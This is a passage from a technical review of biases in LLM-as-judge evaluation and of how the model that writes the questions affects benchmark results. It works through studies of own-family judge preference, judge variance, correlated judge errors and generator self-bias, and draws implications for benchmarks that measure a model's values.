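The obvious test for favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. In a table with one row per judge, this comparison runs along a row. The other three strengths must average −S(f)/3, and the judge's other three interactions must average −RJ(f, f)/3, so

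row contrast = [S(f) + RJ(f, f)] − [−S(f)/3 − RJ(f, f)/3] = 4/3 × [S(f) + RJ(f, f)]

A family with strong answers therefore looks biased even if its judge is perfectly fair. The alternative is to stay in one column, keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. S(f) is then on both sides of the subtraction and cancels:

column contrast = [S(f) + RJ(f, f)] − [S(f) − RJ(f, f)/3] = 4/3 × RJ(f, f)

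| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Column contrast | Own judge's support for the other families | Row contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% | −0.4 |

The contrasts are in percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding. In the row contrast, the Qwen judge seems heavily biased towards Qwen, at 16.0 points, and the Yi judge seems neutral. In the column contrast, both give their own family the same 7.6-point lift. The other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, which accounts for 8.4 of the 16.0 points. They scored Yi's answers low, which hid the Yi judge's preference in the row contrast. Across the four families, the row contrast correlated at 0.95 with the general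 strength of the answers, and the column contrast at −0.24. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had warned that a gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and for others' mixes favouritism with quality.

The average lift of 6.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

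### What might explain the lift

Awuni and colleagues checked whether the own-family lift reflects real differences in quality. Two people with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the own-family coefficient, from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale.

This check is weaker evidence than it looks. All four judges graded every answer, so an answer's quality can't be correlated with whether its judge comes from the same family, and no single quality score per answer could have removed the effect. The test also can't rule out that a judge notices real merits in its own family's answers that the other judges miss.

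Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. The average probability per token was about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family as for the others. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to the regression, the own-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A related judge's odds of favouring an answer therefore went from 35% higher than an unrelated judge's to 12% higher. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, because something else could make an answer both predictable and more likely to be favoured by its own family's judge. A proper test would change an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

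Order affected the verdicts more than family did. In 55.4% of cases, reversing the two answers changed which one the judge picked. A judge that picked at random would contradict itself 50% of the time, so random inconsistency alone can't explain the rate. Gemma's rate was 78.8%, which is what a judge would produce if it ignored the content and picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Because a conflicting pair counts as a tie, position bias can't create an own-family lift, but it can hide one. Among the pairs where the judge picked the same answer both times, the lift was 21.1 points, although Qwen contributed many more of those pairs than Gemma.

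Replacing a balanced panel of all four families with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two respondents also changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between judges, since just removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

### Newer judges

The four families in that experiment date from 2024. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested much newer judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They regraded 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that had human votes, covering nine models from five developers. None of the judges was among the nine, so any preference a judge showed for its own family was not a preference for its own text.

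Han and Kim measured how much more support each judge gave its own developer's models than human voters did, and subtracted the average of the same figure for the other developers. This is a row contrast with human votes as the baseline. It removes the quality that voters see, but it keeps any taste that the judges share and voters don't. All five judges, for example, rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters did, which makes every judge look kinder to its own developer. Their published figures also allow a column contrast, which compares each judge with the judges from other developers on the same models:

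| Judge | Row contrast (points) | Column contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 | −17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 | +11 |

By column, only Flash-Lite clearly prefers its own family, while Haiku and Luna lean towards other families. The Claude figures are uncertain because they rely on only two outside judges, Luna and Flash-Lite, whose scores differed widely. Relative to human voters, Luna gave Anthropic's models 24.5 points more support and Flash-Lite gave them 11 points less. Luna's preference, the largest in the study, was for another developer's models, which fits Anand's finding that own-answer preference explains only a few per cent of the interaction between judges and the systems they grade.

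Judges are often reported to favour themselves, but many of these findings don't hold up under better controls. In September 2026, Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That analysis included comparisons where the judge had written one of the answers, so it measures a judge's preference for its own text as well as for its family's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a baseline for judge quality, and only 51% of earlier self-preference findings stayed statistically significant.

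Han and Kim's rankings depended heavily on the judge. They compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Haiku and Flash-Lite both reached 0.89, Opus and Sonnet 0.67, and Luna only 0.17. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its low score may reflect that setting more than GPT models in general.

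*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found a similar problem with ten respondents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, partly because a length limit cut off some answers. Ten reruns of the Gemini judge never changed whether a model beat the baseline, so run-to-run noise is an unlikely cause.

### What the 94% in *CyclicJudge* means

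*CyclicJudge* is one of the most striking results on judges, because it attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to the choice of judge. Five models graded each other and themselves on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 general questions, scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated mental health conversations, scored from 1 to 5. These are the average scores on MT-Bench:

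| Respondent | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

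*CyclicJudge* models each respondent's scores separately, as the sum of the respondent's average, the effects of the question, the particular answer and the judge, and a residual. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the variance was 0.393 between questions, 0.427 between judges and 0.830 in the residual, with almost none from resampling the answer. The judge therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance in a single score. With a single judge and one answer to each question, averaging over 80 questions reduces the question and residual parts to 0.005 and 0.010 but leaves the judge's part at 0.427, which is then 97% of the total. Generalizability theory predicts the same limit on the benefit of adding questions.

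Like Messing's figures, this one describes how far a single model's score would move with a different judge, and any offset common to all respondents cancels in a comparison. *CyclicJudge* estimates offsets separately for each respondent, so they mix that common part with the interaction between judge and respondent. Averaging each judge's offsets in the table over the five respondents gives the common part, which is about 61% of the variance between judges on MT-Bench and 54% on MindEval. The rest is interaction, which affects comparisons.

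Even that remainder is large. On MT-Bench its variance is about 0.21, while the questions, answers and residual together add only about 0.02 to the variance of an average score. If a study compared these five models using one judge, about 90% of its error variance would still come from the choice of judge.

Much of the interaction involves the two weaker models. With only Gemini, GPT and Claude in the comparison, the interaction falls to about 6% of the variance between judges, or roughly 0.15 points per score. But these three models' averages are only 0.14 points apart, so the choice of judge can easily change which of them ranks first. Across the whole table, three different models rank first depending on the judge.

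MT-Bench scores aren't zero-sum, so a judge can score every respondent highly. Comparing its scores for its own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers would therefore make a lenient judge look biased. After subtracting the respondent's average score and the judge's average offset, every judge still scores its own answers higher than expected on both benchmarks. The excess ranges from 0.27 points for Llama to 1.15 for Qwen on MT-Bench, and from 0.06 for GPT to 0.80 for Claude on MindEval.

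Such a lift need not be favouritism. The Qwen judge, for example, scored all five respondents between 7.87 and 8.02, so it hardly distinguished them. The other judges scored Qwen's answers much lower than the rest, which makes the Qwen judge's flat scores look like favouritism. But a judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones will tend to overrate weak models, including itself if it is weak.

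### Rotating judges instead of crossing them

*CyclicJudge* corrects for judges' offsets by assigning judges in a round-robin. If a respondent writes five answers to each question, a different judge grades each one, so every judge grades the same number of answers and the offsets cancel out. If it writes only one, the judges take turns across the questions, which should be shuffled first so that no judge gets all the questions on one subject.

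The researchers compared four ways to spend five gradings per question on MT-Bench and counted how often each picked a different top model than the full data did:

| Method | Wrong top model |
|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges grade the same answer | 27% |
| Round-robin | 20% |

With a single judge, the error rate stayed near 50% even with ten times as many gradings. The comparison counts only gradings, though, and the round-robin in this test needs five answers per question, while the third method needs one.

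The round-robin estimates the score that the full panel would give, so it has the same biases as that panel. If a judge's offset varies from question to question, for example because it is strict about medical advice and lenient about poetry, the variation goes into the residual, and its effect shrinks with more data. An own-family lift does not shrink. Claude's 0.80-point lift on MindEval adds 0.16 points to its average over five judges, however many conversations they grade. Claude leads there by 0.50 points, so the lift doesn't change the winner. For a value benchmark with thousands of dilemmas and a tight budget, a round-robin would still be much better than a single judge, provided that every judge grades enough answers from each respondent to estimate RJ.

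### How often a common offset cancels

Large offsets shared across respondents seem to be normal. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to questions as right or wrong. Switching the judge moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points but rarely affected accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' average marks for the same essays ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below them, on a 1,000-point scale. These offsets also changed with the quality of the essay, so they would cancel only partly when respondents are compared.

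In some benchmarks, differences in judge leniency barely affect the ranking. The five judges in *GIM* differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, yet their rankings of 53 model configurations had an average correlation of 0.996. The judges check answers against specific criteria, usually about six, which leaves less room for personal preference. The configurations also covered a wide range of ability, which makes any ranking easier to reproduce. MindEval has both features to some degree, since it uses clinical criteria and its respondents' average scores range from 2.5 to 4.4. Four of its five judges produced the same ranking.

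Value profiles are probably closer to the hard case. Differences between respondents can be small, as with the Care ratings in AIRiskDilemmas, and judges rarely have a checklist for deciding whether an answer favours Care or Justice.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each pair and treated the majority label as correct.

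The judges were often wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As the panel grows, the formula approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

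Using judges from different families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes. Anand's judges, in contrast, disagreed more than twice as much across families as within them. The type of task may explain part of this difference. When Kohli had the same nine judges choose the better of two answers, as in a quality benchmark, the gap between within-family and cross-family correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.109.

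Kohli's sentence pairs have no respondents, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the judges' shared errors would cancel when models are compared. None would cancel in a statement about a single model's values. If most judges read any cautious answer as Protection, a panel of nine will agree on a high Protection score, and that agreement will look like strong evidence. Han and Kim report that in Arena's analysis, when all twelve judges preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, although a single vote is a noisy standard.

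### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Judges also change when developers release new versions and retire old ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges. They compared each judge with the next larger or newer one on three sets of answer pairs with known preferences, for 18 comparisons in total.

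Accuracy clearly improved only from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one, and only on two of the three sets. Successive MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. No judge was best on every set, and better judges still had biases. On one set, reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax release's.

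Successive releases aren't necessarily interchangeable, even if they are similarly accurate. Two judges that are each right 85% of the time could disagree on as many as 30% of pairs if their mistakes don't overlap, and the disagreements could favour particular respondents. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't rank respondents, so their data can't show whether this happens. Researchers who change a value benchmark's judge should regrade all earlier respondents' stored answers with the new one, because otherwise a respondent's score could depend on when they tested it.

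### From quality to values

When a judge grades quality, an own-family lift means that it scores its own family's answers as better. In a value benchmark, no answer is better. A Claude judge might score Claude's answers higher on honesty, on care or on neither, and the familiarity explanation doesn't predict which. The lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found therefore can't be used even as a rough estimate of RJ(r, j, v).

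Judge offsets don't carry over well even between quality benchmarks. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harsher on MindEval. A value benchmark needs its own pilot, with its own dilemmas and the judges that will be used in the full run.

These experiments also gave all respondents questions from existing sets, so they don't measure the generator's effect. One result suggests that the source of the questions matters, however. Awuni and colleagues measured an own-family lift of 7.7 points on prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval but only 3.9 on prompts from WildBench, a collection of requests from real users. The sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed only to who wrote the prompts.

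## Experiments that change who writes the items

Several studies have kept the respondents the same and changed the model that writes the questions. Most of them tested skills such as translation and coding, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

### Six models read each other's transcripts

Li and colleagues ran the cleanest crossing of this kind for EvalDetectBench, which measures whether a model can tell a test from real use. They took coding sessions that developers had published, in which one of six models had acted as the assistant. Each of the six models then read about 50 transcripts from every model, including its own, and answered two questions about whether the conversation was a test. A transcript's score is the share of "test" answers, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The readers are the respondents here because the benchmark measures their answers, although the paper calls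 them judges.

A two-way analysis of variance splits the variance in the roughly 1,800 scores among four sources:

| Source | Share of variance | Equivalent in a value benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 11.25% | G, a tilt that affects every respondent |
| Reader | 27.08% | R, the differences between respondents |
| Generator × reader | 3.21% | RG, one respondent's reaction to one generator |
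| Residual | 58.47% | Differences between transcripts, and noise |

Ideally, the generator's share would be zero, because every transcript came from real use and the right answer is the same whichever model was the assistant. But readers gave Claude's transcripts an average score of 0.41, GPT's 0.53 and Gemini's 0.60. With six generators, chance alone would produce a share of only about 0.3%.

The F statistic compares the generator's variance per degree of freedom with the residual's. Six generators have five degrees of freedom, so the generator's figure is 11.25 / 5 = 2.25. The residual has about 1,750, so its figure is 58.47 / 1,750 = 0.033. Their ratio is the published F of 67.2, and chance would give about 1. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that, because the six readers seem to have read the same transcripts, so their scores are not independent. But even if the readers had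 agreed completely about each transcript, F would be about 11, still far above chance.

Most of the generator's effect cancels when researchers compare readers. Based on the published shares, the variance between generators is about 0.40 times the variance between readers, and the variance from the interaction between generator and reader is about 0.11 times. With unlimited transcripts from one generator, the generalizability coefficient for comparing readers would therefore be 1 / 1.11 = 0.90. The index of dependability, which applies to a single reader's score, would be 1 / 1.51 = 0.66. Both figures are rough because they rely on only six generators.

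Own-family effects were small. Readers gave an average score of 0.498 to transcripts from their own family and 0.521 to transcripts from other families. The published averages are consistent with a design that has two models from each of three families. In that design, every generator and reader counts equally in both averages, so the main effects cancel and the gap of 0.023 is a fair estimate of the own-family effect.

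Li and colleagues separated the effect of the models' style from that of the users' tasks by cutting each conversation down to the user's first message and the assistant's reply, then replacing the reply with one from the reader. With the original replies, Claude's conversations looked the least test-like (0.57, against 0.68 to 0.72 for the other five models). With the reader's replies, they looked the most test-like (0.49, against 0.39 to 0.43). Claude's users had made the most test-like requests, but Claude's style of reply had more than offset this.

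Rewriting part of a transcript did not remove the generator's influence. When readers regenerated up to the last nine messages, the generator's share of the variance stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. If the same is true of dilemmas, having a second model rewrite the ending of a story would leave most of the first model's influence in place.

The generator also affected the ranking of the models. The benchmark's main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. When the real transcripts came from a mix of generators, the ranking of six models correlated at 0.83 with their ranking on transcripts from their own families. A small adjustment for each generator family's average raised the correlation to 0.89. With six models, the correlation is 0.83 if three separate pairs of neighbours swap places or one model moves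 two places, and 0.89 if two pairs swap. Before the adjustment, the top three models were within 0.02 of each other, and the adjustment raised individual scores by 0.03 to 0.07.

EvalDetectBench treats a model's own-family transcripts as the standard because a deployed model continues its own conversations. A value benchmark has no such natural reference because people write the real dilemmas, and a cautious design leaves out own-family items.

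### One model writes the test and marks it

A model that writes the questions can also grade the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured both effects in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, with 200 texts per language, under three conditions:

- **Writing only:** one of the three models wrote the texts, and a separate automatic metric scored the translations.
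- **Judging only:** people had written the texts, and one of the three models scored the translations from 1 to 6.
- **Both:** the same model wrote the texts and scored the translations.

Each condition gave every translator an average rank from 1 (best) to 3. The self-bias is

self-bias = rank in the model's own test − average rank in the other two models' tests

A negative number means that a model does better on its own test. Like the column contrast for judges, this measure removes the effect of the translator's general skill.

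| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Judging only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 | −0.37 |

When the same model filled both roles, every model came first in its own test, so a developer choosing a translation system would have picked a different winner depending on which model built the benchmark. Claude's average rank was 1.12 in its own test, but it came last in the other two, with 1.56 and 1.78.

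Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because the combined bias is significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. This is less clear from the judging-only results, because the combined bias is larger than the bias from judging alone only for Claude, and smaller for Gemini and GPT-4.1. The judging-only condition used different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the judge caused most of the combined effect.

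Ties also affect the estimates for individual models. Without ties, the three ranks in each test would add up to 6, but they add up to only 4.1 to 4.5 because tied translations share the better rank. Claude's test had the lowest total, which makes every translator look good in that test. Subtracting each test's average rank before comparing changes the combined figures to −0.27 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude. The overall average is still −0.37.

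The writing bias seems to come largely from repetitive text. The prompts asked for many topics, styles and lengths, but the models had limited command of these languages. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating phrases. Gemini was usually better than the others at translating its own repetitive texts cleanly. Between the 50 least varied texts and the 50 most varied, the writing bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude.

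When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the combined bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. This somewhat eases the concern about value benchmarks in English but raises it for multilingual ones. Fluency may not remove the bias for every model, though. When the same three models wrote and judged general chatbot questions, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in both English and Korean and −0.22 in Bemba, so its fluency made almost no difference.

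### Where an own-test advantage comes from

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied self-bias in tests with an answer key. Seven models each wrote a maths test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. A model's relative performance is its accuracy divided by the average accuracy of the seven, which largely removes differences in difficulty. Its self-bias is

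self-bias = relative performance on its own test − relative performance on a human-written test

If a model scores 10% above average on the human-written test and 20% above average on the test it wrote itself, its self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline, because some of the seven models had probably seen the questions in training. This makes those models look worse on nearly every generated test and the others look better. Relative performance always averages 1 across the seven models, so the distortions cancel in the average self-bias but still affect individual models' figures.

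The researchers then measured three possible causes separately. To isolate style, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions. To isolate the choice of subjects, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of people, reword and answer each model's own questions. To isolate errors in the answer key, they paired human-written questions with each model's own answers.

| | Maths | Language understanding |
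|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subjects | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Errors in the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three causes overlap, so their separate effects add up to more than the total effect. The answer key matters most because a model that gets a question wrong when writing the key will often make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct.

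Pooling questions from different generators reduced self-bias more than repairing the questions did. In the main maths experiment, the models shared their topic lists, paraphrased each other's questions and checked each other's answer keys, which together reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling then reduced it to 0.022, and giving less weight to the more biased generators brought it to 0.014.

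The number of generators mattered more than the number of questions, as generalizability theory predicts. With the total number of questions fixed, going from three generators to seven reduced the self-bias of a simple pool from 0.031 to 0.008. Going from 50 questions per topic to 200 left it at about 0.021.

### A league of eight models

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eight models test each other in mathematics and programming. In each run, every model wrote one question with a reference answer, the other seven answered it, and every model except the answer's author graded each answer. Five runs produced 1,960 gradings per subject. In programming, grades ran from 0 to 100.

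The three OpenAI models gave an average of 79.9 to answers from their own family and 70.9 to the rest, a gap of 9.0 points (p = 0.027). The two DeepSeek models had a gap of only 0.8 points. Guo and colleagues note that the OpenAI gap may partly reflect stronger answers, and their table of average scores by judge and respondent supports this. The five judges from other developers also scored OpenAI's answers 7.0 points higher than the rest, which leaves about 2.0 points for family preference. Outside judges scored DeepSeek's answers 1.8 points lower than the rest, so the same correction raises DeepSeek's preference to about 2.6 points, which is similarly small.

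The generators' questions also differed in difficulty. The other models averaged 80.5 on o3-mini's programming questions and 66.2 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although each generator wrote only five. No model answers its own questions or grades its own answers, so the league has the same false gaps as own-family exclusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was by far the strictest judge, giving scores about 12 points below average, and it graded every model except itself.

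These false gaps are large enough to reorder models with similar scores. In programming, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third with 77.9, GPT-4.1 fourth with 76.6 and o1 fifth with 76.3. Fitting the additive model to the published averages reverses the order, with o1 at 77.2, GPT-4.1 at 76.9 and DeepSeek-R1 at 76.6. Each published score has a 95% confidence interval of nearly 3 points either way, so the three models are effectively tied in both rankings.

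### Benchmarks with a second generator

Some benchmarks use more than one generator to check whether the choice of generator affected their results. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write about 600 code-completion tasks. They tested nine newer models, six from the generators' families and three from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

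They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a model passes a task. It controls for the tested model, the generator's family, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the solution, and it includes a term for tasks that the tested model's own family wrote. Because of these controls, that term measures only the own-family advantage, which was small and not statistically significant.

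This is the right estimator, and the three models with no related generator help show how hard each set of tasks is. But a single term for all three families could average out an advantage in one and a disadvantage in another, as happened in DynamicMCPBench. The tested models were also newer than the generators, so the result is weak evidence about how a model does on tasks it wrote itself. The nine models' rankings on the three generators' tasks had correlations of at least 0.91.

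In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the seven judges were 17.8 points less accurate on Claude's flawed answers than on GPT-4o's. The judges' rankings on the two sets still correlated at 0.84 or higher for factual errors, logical errors, overclaiming and consistency when the answers swapped positions. More surprisingly, the judges that were best at spotting factual errors tended to be worst at noticing missing qualifications, whichever model had written the flawed answer.

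The paper also reports a test of whether GPT-4o had an advantage in judging the flawed answers it wrote. GPT-4o ranked sixth of the seven judges, but this doesn't rule out an own-family effect, since it might have ranked seventh on neutral items.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

In these studies, changing the generator usually moves the scores a lot and the rankings only a little. This fits the formula for W, in which a generator's main effect cancels from comparisons. But a rank correlation is a forgiving test. The table shows the Spearman correlation when the first and second models swap places, the third and fourth swap places, and so on down the list:

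| Number of models | Pairs that swap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.98 |

Four pairs of neighbors in a ranking of nine models could swap places, leaving only one model in its original position, and the correlation would still be above DevBench's minimum of 0.91. Likewise, three pairs of the seven judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* could swap, and the correlation would still be above that paper's minimum of 0.84. The correlations alone can't show whether such swaps happened.

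DevBench has several pairs of models that could easily swap ranks. GPT-5.5 passed 43.5% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 32.6% and Mistral Medium 3.5 32.1%. With about 600 tasks per generator, the standard error of each pass rate could be as high as 2 percentage points, so chance largely determines which of two such models ranks higher on one generator's tasks. The correlation stays high because the nine models' pass rates range from 18.0% to 43.5%, and no plausible change of generator would put the weakest model at the top.

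The effect of the spread is easy to calculate. Suppose that each respondent reacts to each generator in its own way, by a typical amount of 6 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example. If there are enough items to make noise negligible, the expected correlation between the respondents' scores on two generators' items is

correlation = respondent variance / (respondent variance + RG variance)

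If the respondents typically differ by 25 points, the correlation is 0.0625 / 0.0661 = 0.95. If they differ by 10 points, it is 0.74, and if they differ by 5, it is 0.41. The generators disagree by the same amount in all three cases, so a high correlation can result from including some very weak models in the study. Differences in spread could also partly explain why the rankings from EpiQAL's two generators agreed better on some parts of the benchmark than on others.

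Experiments are more informative when they report the gap between each pair of respondents separately for each generator, with a confidence interval for the change in the gap. For DevBench, this would show whether GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro on all three generators' tasks or only some.

### Why skill tests are a weak guide to values

Skill tests have a strong common factor, because a more capable model does better on nearly any reasonable set of questions. Values have no such factor to keep rankings stable across question sets, so value profiles may well resemble the 5-point case more than the 25-point one.

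The average level also matters more in a value benchmark than in a coding benchmark. If one generator's coding tasks are 18 points harder than another's, nobody concludes that models have become worse at coding. But researchers do ask which value a model puts first, and a tilt of 18 points against Privacy would change the answer. Much smaller tilts could too. In AIRiskDilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest-rated value would beat its lowest-rated one only about 60% of the time, so a tilt of 10 points would make them equal.

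When items have right answers, researchers can also use those answers to catch the generator's mistakes. Kumarappan and colleagues could run each task's code, and Yuan and colleagues could compare several models' answers with the answer key. Dilemmas have no answer key, and a story that makes honesty too easy can still pass checks for grammar and realism.

Skill tests may exaggerate self-bias in one respect, because most of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured came from wrong answer keys, which have no direct equivalent in a forced-choice value benchmark. The other two causes, style and choice of subjects, also apply to dilemmas, but their combined effect was small, at 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding. Own-family effects in value benchmarks could therefore be modest even if the generator's effect on all respondents is large.

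EvalDetectBench is the closest analogue to a value benchmark, because its readers judge the character of a text instead of solving a problem. Relative to the differences between readers, its ratios are 0.40 for the generator and 0.11 for the interaction, a reasonable first guess for planning a pilot. The pilot would still have to measure the ratios for each value, using dilemmas from several generators. RoleConflictBench's second set of stories, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a more direct test because its questions are about values.

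## How far value results move when the generator changes

Few researchers have rebuilt a value benchmark with a second generator, and no published study seems to directly compare a model's full value ranking under two generators. Two benchmarks of conflicting duties come closest to doing so. RoleConflictBench sets social roles against each other, and IDP-Bench sets a user's request against other people's privacy.

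### Role conflicts from two generators

Shin and colleagues made two versions of RoleConflictBench's stories, one with GPT-4.1 and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one story, the narrator, a judge, has promised to attend his daughter's open class but must also read a new appellate ruling before a hearing. The respondent picks the role he should put first. Each side of the conflict has an urgency level from 1 (routine) to 3 (critical).

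The main result is a sensitivity score, which measures how closely a respondent follows urgency. For each pair of roles, p_high, p_equal and p_low are the shares of stories in which one role wins when its situation is more urgent, equally urgent or less urgent than the other's. A respondent that cared only about urgency would have 1, 0.5 and 0. The score averages the squared distances from those values over all role pairs:

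S = 100 × average of [(p_high − 1)² + (p_equal − 0.5)² + (p_low − 0)²]

Lower scores mean that the respondent follows urgency more closely. A respondent that always picks the same role from a pair, however urgent the other one is, scores 125. One that chooses at random scores 50 in theory, so Shin and colleagues conclude that all ten of their models, at 72 to 86, do worse than chance. But each pair has only three stories for each urgency relation. With so few stories, random variation adds 0.25 / 3 to each squared term, which would raise a random respondent's measured score to about 75. The models therefore score close to chance, although their choices aren't random, since a role won somewhat more often when it was more urgent.

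Shin and colleagues ran four of the models on both versions:

| Respondent | GPT-4.1's stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |

The four models rank in the same order on both versions, but when the generator changes and the respondents stay the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over GPT-4.1 grows from 1.2 points to 7.2. The two Gemini models also improve by 3.0 points more on average than the two GPT models, which is consistent with an own-family advantage. Shin and colleagues conclude that models have no advantage on their own stories, because Flash beats GPT-4.1 even on the stories that GPT-4.1 wrote, but that comparison mixes any own-story advantage with general skill.

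Nearly all of that difference comes from Flash. Flash-Lite, the smaller model in the same family, improved by 1.0 point, about as much as GPT-4.1-mini. If the effect is real, a model may have an advantage on its own writing that the rest of its family doesn't share, although two generators are too few to show that authorship is the cause.

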